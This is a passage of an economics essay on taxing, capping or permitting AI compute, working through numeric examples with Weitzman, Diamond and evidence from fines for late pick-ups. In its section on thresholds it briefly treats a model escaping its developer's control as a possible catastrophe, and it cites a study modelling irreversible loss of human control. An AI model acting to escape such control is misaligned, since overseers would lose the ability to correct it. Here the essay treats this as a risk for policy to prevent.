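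The industry may also move more slowly than the 90 per cent figure implies. In 2026 Virginia's Senate proposed ending the exemption from 2027, and The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption* reports an estimate that this would raise more than $1.9 billion in state and local revenue over two years. Revenue would be that high only if many companies stayed and paid the tax, at least at first. This is plausible, because a company can't move a finished data centre and has to replace much of its equipment every three to five years.

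A national compute tax would remove the advantage of moving between states. Developers could still move abroad, though power, security and American export rules make building there harder. Congress could also tax American developers on all the compute they use, wherever the data centre is, so that moving work abroad would not lower their bill. The tax authority would then need reliable records from data centres in other countries.

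## Should the tax be higher for developers who barely respond?

Suppose a government wants each developer to use no more than 70 units of compute, which costs $20 a unit. In the running example, a tax of $10 per unit is enough to bring the profit-led developer down from 80 units. The mission-led developer, whose leaders would pay an extra $300 per unit, starts at 380. The 70th unit is worth $330 to it, so the tax has to be $310 to bring it down to 70. Each developer cuts one unit for each extra dollar of tax, but the mission-led developer has to cut 310 units instead of ten.

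The government could not charge everyone $310, because the profit-led developer would stop buying compute altogether once the tax reached $80.

The $310 tax is also right only if the mission-led developer can find the money. It spends $7,600 on compute before the tax and would spend $23,100 afterwards, including the tax. If its budget stayed at $7,600, a tax of about $89 would cut its purchases to 70 units. If its backers promised to pay half of every tax bill, the government would have to charge $620. A government that didn't know the developer's finances could raise the tax step by step until purchases fell to 70, as Baumol and Oates proposed for pollution.

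### When carrying on is the right result

The textbook corrective tax is set equal to the marginal harm, not chosen to reach a target of 70 units. Suppose each unit of compute does $10 of harm to other people. With a $10 tax, the mission-led developer buys 370 units. The cut is small, but the developer has given up every unit worth less than its full cost of $30, including the harm. If the government forced the developer down to 70 units, it would lose another 300, worth on average $150 more than their full cost, for a total loss of $45,000.

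By this reasoning, greater harm justifies a higher rate, but a weak response never does. Suppose the harm from each unit grows with the developer's scale, so that the 100th unit does $50 of harm and the 200th does $100. The profit-led developer should then stop at about 53 units, where one more unit does about $27 of harm, and the mission-led developer at about 253, where one more does about $127. The mission-led developer should pay nearly five times as much tax on its last unit because that unit does more harm at its larger scale. A profit-led developer with enough customers to want 380 units should pay the same amount on its last unit.

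### Does a mission's value count?

The case for letting the mission-led developer carry on relies on its own valuation of compute, and $300 of that valuation comes from its leaders' mission. If the government counts only part of the $300 as a benefit to society, it should add the rest to the tax. With $10 of harm per unit, the results are:

| Share of the mission's value that counts | Tax per unit | Units bought |
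|---|---|---|
| All | $10 | 370 |
| Half | $160 | 220 |
| A third | $210 | 170 |
| None | $310 | 70 |

So the correct tax is $310 if the mission's value is not counted and $10 if it is counted in full.

The argument for counting it in full is that economists normally measure a benefit by what people will pay, whatever their reasons. People who grow orchids for love pay the same tax on heating a greenhouse as people who grow them for sale. If officials could disregard a purpose they thought foolish, they could tax almost any unpopular cause out of existence. The $300 might even be too low, because outsiders would also benefit if the mission succeeded.

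However, the government could count some benefits twice. If the leaders value compute because they expect it to cure diseases, the government will already have counted those cures as a benefit to the patients. The leaders may also be spending other people's money. Part of the couple of hundred billion dollars that Mark Zuckerberg was prepared to misspend belonged to shareholders who cannot outvote him, although they bought their shares knowing that he was in control.

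A gain in rank is harder to defend, because it comes at a rival's expense. In the earlier contest, four developers compete for a prize worth $1,600, and each buys 15 units at $20. One more unit raises the buyer's expected winnings by about $20 and lowers its rivals' winnings by the same amount, so society spends $20 on resources and gains nothing. If all four bought one unit each, they would have the same chances of winning and save $1,120 in total. Reducing their purchases to that level would take a tax of $280 per unit, even if compute harmed no one else. Real competition between developers is less wasteful because customers benefit from better models, so the government should leave out only the part of the value that comes from beating a rival.

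A developer that fears that a worse developer will win would reply that its rank matters to everybody. It may be right, but if four developers each believe they are the safest, at least three of them are wrong.

A mistaken belief can inflate the mission's value in the same way. If the leaders think each unit does $300 of good but it does only $100, the right tax is $210. To set that rate, the government has to estimate AI's benefits more accurately than the people building it do.

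Counting the value in full also fails when nobody can compensate the victims. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify* (2025), a study of carbon taxes, notes that a tax equal to the marginal damage would be best if the government could compensate winners and losers without distorting their choices. Such compensation is difficult even for fuel bills, which take a larger share of poorer households' incomes, and after a catastrophe it may be impossible. A small risk can still have a price. If one more unit of compute raised the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in ten trillion, the expected harm would be $10. But no dollar figure is obviously right for everyone's death, and the people who bear the risk have not agreed to accept it in exchange for money. Faivre and Cen think that some lesser harms, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, may also be poor candidates for taxation because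 they violate people's rights.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

The mission-led developer in the example at least pays the right price for the harm it does, but a developer that thinks the harm unlikely may not respond properly even to a correctly calculated tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* with a model of one developer and one regulator. The developer can release its product to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it also exposes more people to it. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, and neither persuades the other.

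One option is to bill the developer for damage after it happens. Suppose a product would earn $5 million, and the regulator thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100 million of damage, an expected harm of $10 million. The developer puts the chance at 1 per cent, so it expects a bill of only $1 million and releases the product. A developer that saw no chance of damage would ignore the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this kind of tax works perfectly if the regulator and developer agree about the risk, but not if they disagree.

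When Guerreiro and colleagues limit the tax to the developer's sales revenue, billing for actual damage fails even if both sides hold the same beliefs, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it could be made to pay. This matters most for catastrophes, which could cost far more than any developer owns.

The regulator could instead charge developers in advance for the harm it expects. A bill of $10 million would stop the release in the example. Setting the tax on testing is harder. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it values the test more than the regulator does and wants to include too many people. The right tax therefore depends on how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator cannot observe. If asked, a developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. If the regulator sets one rate to suit the average developer,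 the most optimistic will still test on too many people and the least optimistic on too few.

At the release stage, the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. It can charge nothing if the product looks beneficial and take all the revenue if it looks harmful. But this works because the developer in the model gains only revenue from a release. A developer whose leaders valued each user at an extra $300 would release the product even for free, so to deter a release, the tax would have to take all the revenue plus another $300 per user.

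Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator limit the number of users in the test and decide after seeing the results whether to allow a full release. In their model, every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator and wants a test at least as large as the limit, so all developers test on the right number of people. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos as a real example of such a test, though Anthropic chose the restriction itself.

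They object to a constant charge per user. They accept that a tax could do as well as the limit if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number of users, but such a tax is effectively a limit. They also judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk and the regulator is wrong, the policy they call best will hold back a useful product.

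Other models lead to different conclusions. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Joshua Gans found that taxes charged in advance could achieve the best outcome in his study of a choice between several technologies with uncertain harms. They attribute the difference to the hidden and differing beliefs in their own model. Disagreement among developers may also matter. Zhao (2025), in *Optimal Tax under Dispersed and Distorted Beliefs*, finds that when people with distorted beliefs respond to one another, differences between those beliefs can reverse the policy conclusion.

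### One rate for very different buyers

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer could have its own rate, but an ordinary compute tax has one rate for everybody. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, told the Wall Street Journal that taxing all computing power would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS.

Peter Diamond worked out the best single rate for buyers who do different amounts of harm. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that it is an average of their marginal harms, weighted by each buyer's price response. If buyer i does marginal harm hᵢ and gives up rᵢ units for each extra dollar, the rate is:

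t = (h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + …)/(r₁ + r₂ + …)

Suppose A is a frontier developer that does $100 of harm with each unit of compute and gives up one unit for each extra dollar of tax. B represents all the ordinary buyers, who do $10 of harm per unit and give up nine units. Raising the tax by a dollar then prevents $190 of harm, $100 at A and $90 at B. But when the tax is t dollars, the last unit each buyer purchases is worth t dollars more to them than it costs to supply, so A and B together lose 10t dollars by giving up ten units. Raising the tax is worthwhile until that loss reaches $190, so the best single rate is $19 per unit.

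A therefore pays less than a fifth of the harm it does, while B pays almost twice its own. The $55 rate that comes from simply averaging $100 and $10 would be worse than no tax at all:

| Tax per unit | Loss because A buys the wrong amount | Loss because B buys the wrong amount | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $450 | $5,450 |
| $19 for both | $3,280 | $365 | $3,645 |
| $55 for both | $1,012 | $9,113 | $10,125 |
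| $100 for A, $10 for B | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If A and B pay the same tax rate, A's weak response is a reason to set it lower. If A didn't respond at all, the best rate would fall to $10, because the tax would change only B's purchases, and B does $10 of harm per unit.

The rate may have to be lower still if one buyer's purchases hold back another's. Diamond's article is about crowded facilities such as roads, where a high toll can drive off considerate motorists and leave more room for dangerous ones who don't care about the toll. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of teaching notes on the article, gives an example with two drivers who harm each other. In that example, the best toll is zero, because a higher one would keep one driver at home and bring the other out. Similarly, if a compute tax led a bank to leave the queue for scarce chips,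 its place might go to a frontier developer.

Evidence from cars also suggests that a single tax rate can leave much of the harm uncorrected. In *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2013) used about 120 million records from California's vehicle emissions tests to study how petrol prices affected driving between 1998 and 2008. Drivers of the dirtiest cars responded most. For the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides, a 10 per cent price rise reduced the distance driven by 2.9 per cent over about two years, while the distance hardly changed for the cleanest quarter. The best single petrol tax was therefore about 50 per cent higher than one based on average emissions.

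But even that tax removed only about 30 per cent of the loss from the pollution. Setting a different rate in each county would have removed less than five percentage points more. The largest improvement came from varying the tax by type of vehicle, especially by age.

Nobody has comparable figures for AI. If the most dangerous developers respond least to the tax, the best single tax rate will be below the average harm, whereas in California it was above it.

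### Charging by developer or by scale

Separate rates of $100 for A and $10 for B would remove the whole loss in the example. In the United States, a law that set a special rate for OpenAI or Anthropic by name would probably lead to a lawsuit. The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing named people or companies without a trial. A tax is not necessarily a punishment, but a developer could argue that this one was. Legislatures have much more freedom to tax different kinds of activity at different rates.

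A rate based on motive would also be impractical. Tax inspectors cannot measure a founder's conviction the way they count chips, and every developer would claim to care only about profit if that lowered its bill. A rate based on past responses would be easy to manipulate. A developer could postpone some chip orders in the year when the government measured its response, get a low rate, and buy the chips later. Shortages and long contracts would make even an honest measurement unreliable.

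Scale is a better basis because the government can measure it and it may be related to harm. In the earlier example, where each unit did more harm than the one before, the government could charge 50 cents on the first unit, $1 on the second, and so on. The profit-led developer would stop at about 53 units and the mission-led one at about 253, the right quantity for each. The government would need to estimate how harm grows with scale, but it would not need to know why anyone wanted the compute.

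This schedule would still tempt a developer to split its purchases. Two companies buying 100 units each would pay half as much tax as one company buying 200, even if they used the chips together to train one model. The law would have to treat companies under common control as one buyer, and perhaps add up the compute behind each model. Faivre and Cen warn that thresholds and exemptions encourage this kind of gaming and make a tax harder to enforce. Developers would have the most reason to avoid a threshold that raised the tax on an entire training run, since stopping one unit short could save them a large sum.

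Scale can also be a poor guide to harm. A small model trained on dangerous biological data may be more harmful than a large weather model. If harm depends mainly on what a developer does with its chips, a steeper rate on large purchases could miss the most harmful developers.

### Raising money from developers who barely respond

If the purpose of the tax is to raise money, there is a good case for charging unresponsive buyers more. A $10 tax on the profit-led developer raises $700. Leaving harm aside, it also causes a $50 loss, because the developer no longer buys ten units that were worth $50 more in total than they cost. The same tax on the mission-led developer causes the same loss but raises $3,700. The loss per $100 of revenue is about $7 for the profit-led developer and $1.35 for the mission-led one.

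Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that an AI tax cannot both raise revenue and reduce AI use well. A tax that sharply reduces use shrinks its own base, while one that raises real money can probably do little to slow AI down. The two goals do conflict, but only above a certain rate. For the profit-led developer, a higher tax raises more revenue and reduces compute further until the tax reaches $40, at which point the developer has halved its purchases. Above $40, a higher tax still reduces compute but raises less revenue, so the government has to choose between the two.

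In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood call a compute tax self-defeating because it would slow the growth that pays for public services. That objection is weaker the less developers respond, so a critic cannot easily argue both that developers will ignore a tax and that it will stop them from building.

The possible revenue is small compared with the federal government's needs. Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that a 100 per cent tax would not cover the current federal deficit even if nobody changed their behaviour. Gordon and Patel say that none of the leading AI taxes would do much to reduce the national debt, and they would rather tax capital income more effectively.

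A far smaller tax would pay for oversight of AI. According to Faivre and Cen, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the main federal centre for testing AI models, received at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 financial year and requested $73 million for 2027. A 0.1 per cent tax on the roughly $480 billion of short-lived equipment that the four largest technology companies planned to buy in 2026 would hardly affect their purchases, but it would raise about $480 million, more than six times the institute's request.

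The tax revenue could reduce the harm even if developers bought as much compute as before. Suppose a developer buys 380 units whatever the tax, and each unit does $10 of harm, mostly by making cyberattacks cheaper. A $10 tax raises $3,800. If the government spends $1,000 of it on repairing vulnerable software and this prevents 40 per cent of the harm, the public avoids $1,520 of harm. The government could use the rest to compensate victims or lower other taxes. The repairs have to come before the attacks, so the government should spend some of the money early.

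Faivre and Cen point out that the tax revenue can go to unrelated spending unless the law reserves it for a purpose, though reserved money is harder to redirect when needs change. Tobacco companies already pay fees that help fund their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. An AI regulator funded by a compute tax would have a larger budget when developers bought more chips, which could make it reluctant to tell them to stop. Congress could avoid this by giving the regulator a fixed sum each year and putting the rest of the tax into general revenue.

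## Would limits on quantity work better than a tax?

A $10 tax leaves the mission-led developer with 370 units of compute. A limit could hold it to 70, however much its leaders would pay for more. But in the standard economic comparison of taxes and limits, the fact that a developer barely responds to price favors a limit only with a further premise.

### The cost of guessing wrong

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, starts with a government that has full information. If the government knows that 50 units of compute is the right quantity and that the developer would buy 50 at a tax of $50, the tax and the limit have the same result. The choice matters only when the government must set the tax or limit before it knows what compute is worth to the developer. If compute turns out to be worth more than expected, the developer stays at 50 units under the limit but buys more under the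 tax.

Suppose the next unit is worth a − bx dollars to the developer, as before, plus an error e that the government can't foresee. The error averages zero, and its square averages σ². Each unit does h dollars more harm than the one before. The government sets either the quantity that would be best if e were zero or the tax that would lead to that quantity if e were zero.

When e is not zero, the right quantity changes by e/(b + h), because each extra unit is worth b dollars less to the developer and does h dollars more harm. Under the tax, the developer changes its purchases by e/b, which is too much, because the tax doesn't rise with the harm. Under the limit it doesn't change them at all, which is too little. Being d units away from the right quantity costs society (b + h)d²/2. The average cost of the limit's mistake minus the average cost of the tax's mistake is:

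advantage of the tax = σ²(b − h)/(2b²)

Suppose the government's estimate is equally likely to be $10 too high or $10 too low, so σ² is 100. Let h be 1, and let the 50th unit do $50 of harm. The table shows what happens if compute is worth $10 more than the government expected.

| | Less responsive developer (b = 2) | More responsive developer (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Price response | 0.5 units per dollar | 2 units per dollar |
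| Right quantity | 53.3 units | 56.7 units |
| Quantity under the limit | 50 units | 50 units |
| Quantity under the $50 tax | 55 units | 70 units |
| Loss under the limit | $16.67 | $33.33 |
| Loss under the tax | $4.17 | $133.33 |
| Advantage of the tax | $12.50 | −$100 |

The tax works better on the less responsive developer, whose purchases hardly change when the government misjudges it, so the resulting error is small. The same mistake leads the more responsive developer to buy 13 units too many. Taken alone, then, price insensitivity is a reason to prefer a tax.

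This reason is weak, though. With h at 1, the advantage is largest when b is 2, and it falls to $4.50 when b is 10 and about 50 cents when b is 100. As Weitzman points out, when the curve is very steep, both instruments lead to almost the same quantity, and the choice should depend on other things.

Uncertainty about how the developer responds to price favours a limit. Suppose the developer is equally likely to change its purchases by one unit per dollar or not at all. The average response is half a unit per dollar, the same as for the less responsive developer in the table, but the tax no longer has an advantage. If the response is one unit per dollar, b equals h and the two instruments do equally badly. If there is no response, the developer buys 50 units under either instrument.

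The tax also does worse if compute tends to become more valuable and more dangerous at the same time. A breakthrough that let models speed up AI research would probably have both effects. For the less responsive developer, suppose each unexpected dollar of value comes with 25 cents of extra marginal harm. If compute is worth $10 more than expected, the right quantity is 52.5 units, halfway between the 50 units used under the limit and the 55 used under the tax. If the harm rises by more than that, the limit is better. This link between value and harm is a better argument for limits on frontier AI than price insensitivity is.

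### Whose surprises count?

Weitzman's formula counts every unexpected dollar of value as a benefit to society, so it can be good for the developer to buy more compute when compute turns out to be worth more. But the extra value may come from a founder who has grown more convinced of the mission, and the government may not want to count all of it.

If only a share k of the surprise counts, the advantage of the tax becomes σ²((2k − 1)b − h)/(2b²). For the less responsive developer, the tax and the limit are equally good when k is 3/4, and the limit is better by $37.50 when k is zero. When k is 1/2 or less, the limit is better however unresponsive the developer is.

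If the government can measure a developer's mission in advance, the mission doesn't help the case for limits, because the government can raise the tax by the part it doesn't count. The premise applies to changes the government can't foresee. It seems most convincing when one developer buys more because a rival has just done so, since much of the gain then comes at the rival's expense. It is weaker when customers want more than anyone expected, as Anthropic's seem to have done in the first half of 2026. A government would struggle to tell how much of a developer's new enthusiasm came from customers and how much from rivals.

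### Is there a cliff?

Limits also do better when harm rises very steeply past some point. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be wasteful, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but it would be safer than offering a price and hoping for enough planes.

For AI, the cliff might be the point at which a model can escape its developer's control. Even if such a point exists, a limit on compute is clearly better than a tax only if the government knows roughly where it is. Suppose harm jumps by $10,000 at an unknown point between 100 and 300 units of compute, with every point equally likely. Each unit in that range then has a one in 200 chance of causing the jump, so expected marginal harm is $50 throughout the range, which favours a tax. If the government knew that the jump came between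 195 and 205 units, each of those ten units would have an expected harm of $1,000, and a limit of 195 would be much safer.

The danger may also depend on how the developer uses its compute. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides compute between serving customers, research that makes AI models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is 75 per cent. With no safety research, the monthly risk from the most capable AI model would be about 57 times what a proposed ceiling of roughly 1 per cent allows.

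The danger rises steeply, but safety research can reduce it. If all compute went to safety, the danger would halve about every 2.9 months and fall to the ceiling after 17.2 months. Suppose the government, worried that a rival might catch up, also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Development that would have taken 18 months can then take at most 30. The government can keep this promise and meet the ceiling only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the model assumes. These figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

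According to Gan, a ceiling on risk fixes the level of danger but lets the dates slip, while rules for dividing compute fix the dates but not the danger. A cap on total compute is not a ceiling on risk, because two developers with the same number of chips could spend very different amounts on safety. A steep rise in danger is therefore a strong argument for limiting danger, but a weaker one for limiting compute.

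### Selling a fixed number of permits

A government could set the total quantity and let developers bid for their shares. At $20 a unit, the two developers in the running example want 460 units between them. Suppose the government auctions 300 permits, each good for one unit. Each dollar added to the permit price lowers their combined demand by two units, so the price settles at $80. The profit-led developer drops out, because even its first unit, worth $100, now costs $100 including the permit. The mission-led developer buys all 300 permits, and the government collects $24,000.

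An $80 tax would give the same result, if the government knew that $80 was the right rate. But the two policies diverge when something about the mission-led developer changes:

| Change | Total units with an $80 tax | Total units with 300 permits | Permit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | $80 |
| Its leaders value each unit at $100 more | 400 | 300 | $180 |
| Its backers pay half of its tax or permit bill | 340 | 300 | $160 |
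| It has only $7,600 to spend | 76 | 300 | about $13 |

Permits handle a soft budget better than a tax does. Extra money from backers raises the price of a permit instead of the amount of compute. The government can keep total compute at 300 without knowing the refill share or the strength of the leaders' convictions.

Willingness and ability to pay still decide who gets the compute. In the last row of the table, the mission-led developer can afford only about 233 units and the profit-led one buys the other 67. If the mission-led developer had plenty of money, it would buy all the compute, which is a poor result if much of its mission's value shouldn't count.

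The same amount of compute can also do more harm when it is concentrated in one developer. Taxing every developer at the same rate has this drawback too, but individual caps avoid it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis to permits, finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. In the earlier example, where each unit does 50 cents more harm than the developer's previous one, a developer with 300 units does $22,500 of harm. If individual caps let the profit-led developer keep its 80 units and limited the other developer to 220, the total harm would be $13,700.

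Weitzman shows that the case for prices over quantity limits gets stronger when there are many independent producers, because those with the lowest costs produce more and some of the government's errors cancel out. But there are few frontier developers, and they buy similar chips and react to the same breakthroughs. Unexpected changes in their costs are probably similar, so the government's errors would mostly add up.

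A cap can also reduce compute use during a shortage, when a moderate tax only cuts into the seller's margin. In the earlier example, where the profit-led developer was the only buyer of 80 units, suppose each unit cost $5 to make. A tax would have to reach $35 per unit to bring the developer down to 60 units. The government could get the same result by issuing 60 permits, without knowing the seller's costs.

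### What a determined developer could still do

Each kind of limit leaves a developer with some way to pursue its goal, and each requires different information.

| Rule | What a determined developer could still do | What the government must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for large training runs | Train just below the size that needs a licence | Whether a run crosses the line and meets the licence's conditions |
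| Compute cap for each developer | Get more capability from each unit, or work through another company | All the compute each developer owns or rents |
| Tradable permits | Outbid its rivals, or save permits for one enormous run | Each developer's use and the permits it holds |
| Tax that rises steeply above a threshold | Pay it, if its backers cover enough of the bill | The compute behind each developer or model |

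A licence can need less measurement than a tax. Weitzman notes that it may be cheap to check whether a polluter has reached a standard but expensive to record its exact output. Similarly, an inspector might be able to tell that a training run was far above a threshold without counting every hour of processing. But it is much harder to check that the model is safe enough to license.

Governments have so far used compute as a stand-in for that judgment. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but think it may be the only workable one until public agencies can evaluate AI systems well. They see little downside in using a threshold to decide who must register with the government. But a hard cap set in the wrong place could stop useful work or let a dangerous model through.

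*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for thresholds that would trigger a pause, distinguishes the total number of operations in a training run from the number a cluster of chips can perform each second. If the government capped only the speed, a patient developer could still perform more operations by training for longer. The proposal also calls for regulators to have the power to revise thresholds quickly, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a capable model needs. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, notes that if a new model needs half as much processing for the same 1,000 tokens, a compute tax on them halves. Under a compute cap, the developer could sell twice as many tokens.

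A temporary pause is also weaker if developers can keep buying chips, because they can use the extra compute to make up some of the lost time. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The delay is meant to leave more compute for safety, but a developer in a hurry could still put half into research and progress faster.

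*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a detailed cap-and-trade system for AI, intended to reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete rather than to improve safety. The system covers customers' use of models but exempts training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computation would hurt advanced research. It would therefore not limit frontier training runs, and it might even free some compute for them if a developer served fewer customers to save allowances.

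Their system might not fix the total either. The government would give each company free allowances equal to its computation multiplied by a benchmark for the power each operation needs and by a factor for special circumstances. If that factor were 1, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark could keep running as many operations as before. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would compute less, but their proof treats each company's allowance as fixed. If more computation this year earned a larger allowance later, companies would have less reason to cut back.

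They would let companies save unused allowances for later years. That may be harmless for emissions, but a frontier developer could use allowances saved over several years on one very large training run. They also propose harsh penalties for companies that exceed their allowances. The size of the penalty matters because a low one would make the cap work like a tax. If the government sold 300 permits in the running example but charged only $60 for each unit used without a permit, no developer would pay more than $60 for a permit. The two developers would use a total of 340 units, just as they would with a $60 tax. Basketball's restrictions on trades avoid this problem because a team can't pay to be exempt from them.

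A tax that rises with scale lies between a flat tax and a cap. Weitzman mentions a two-tiered price but sets it aside to compare simpler instruments. Suppose the tax is $10 a unit up to 200 units and $400 a unit beyond that. The profit-led developer buys 70 units and never reaches the higher rate. The mission-led developer values its 200th unit at $200, so it stops there if the higher rate is above $180. At $400, its backers would have to cover more than 55 per cent of the tax on further units for it to buy more.

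However, the developer would pay the tax and buy a unit beyond the threshold if it valued that unit at more than $420. That is useful if the government has set the threshold too low, but it is a serious flaw if exceeding the threshold would be catastrophic. When harm rises gradually and the government knows how fast, a tax that rises with the harm works better than a flat tax or a limit. The more responsive developer in the example would buy exactly 56.7 units if the tax rose by $1 with each unit.

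In the United States, a steep tax might also be easier to pass than a limit on quantity. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need a larger majority to overcome a Senate filibuster. A rate so high that nobody would pay it might not qualify, because the procedure excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Faivre and Cen see taxes as an addition to other AI rules, not as a replacement.

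### Could a charge weaken voluntary restraint?

So far, the developers in the examples have bought every unit worth its cost to them. A real developer may buy less out of caution, and a tax could weaken that caution. Suppose the mission-led developer wants 380 units but stops at 300 because its leaders are worried about the danger. If they take a $10 tax as permission to buy whatever they can pay for, the developer will buy 370 units, 70 more than it did without the tax.

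The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks, they only counted how often parents collected their children late. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of ten shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late, and removed it after the sixteenth week. The other four never had a fine.

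| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that before the fine, parents worried about what the centre might do if they were late too often. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was ten shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The fine was also small, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim every fine has this effect, and they accept that a very large one might have stopped parents from coming late at all.

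*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) found a more mixed pattern in a laboratory experiment. The experimenters paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. A fine payable to the partner didn't change average performance, but people who cared about others did less of the work, while more selfish people did more. When the fine went to the experimenter, the people who cared about others became more likely to do their work. Kornhauser and colleagues think this is because these people saw the payment as a penalty, not as the price of letting their partner down. An AI tax paid to the treasury resembles the fine paid to the experimenter more than a payment to the people at risk would.

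The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine had more success with late parents. From January 2013 it charged them between €1 and €10 for each quarter-hour, depending on their income, and could exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40 per cent, from 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents for a year and explained the charge as a matter of respect for staff. It had not excluded anyone, but Deschamps and Pénin think the threat mattered because parents still couldn't be sure they would face nothing worse than the charge.

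This evidence is weaker than the Israeli study's in that there was no comparison group. Only 11 of the 32 centres had usable records for 2012, and Deschamps and Pénin assumed that the others were similar. If the centres with the most late parents kept the best records, the real fall was smaller. In three of the 11, late pick-ups increased.

Parents' behavior is weak evidence of how a company with a board and lawyers will behave. Frontier developers also know that a government can do worse than tax them, since the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. But some of their restraint that year was voluntary, and a tax could weaken it if they came to believe that paying settled their responsibility for the danger. Permits could weaken it too, since a developer that has paid for the right to use 300 units may feel entitled to use them all. A government that charges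 for compute should therefore keep the power to stop a dangerous training run, and say publicly that paying the tax does not give a developer permission for one.
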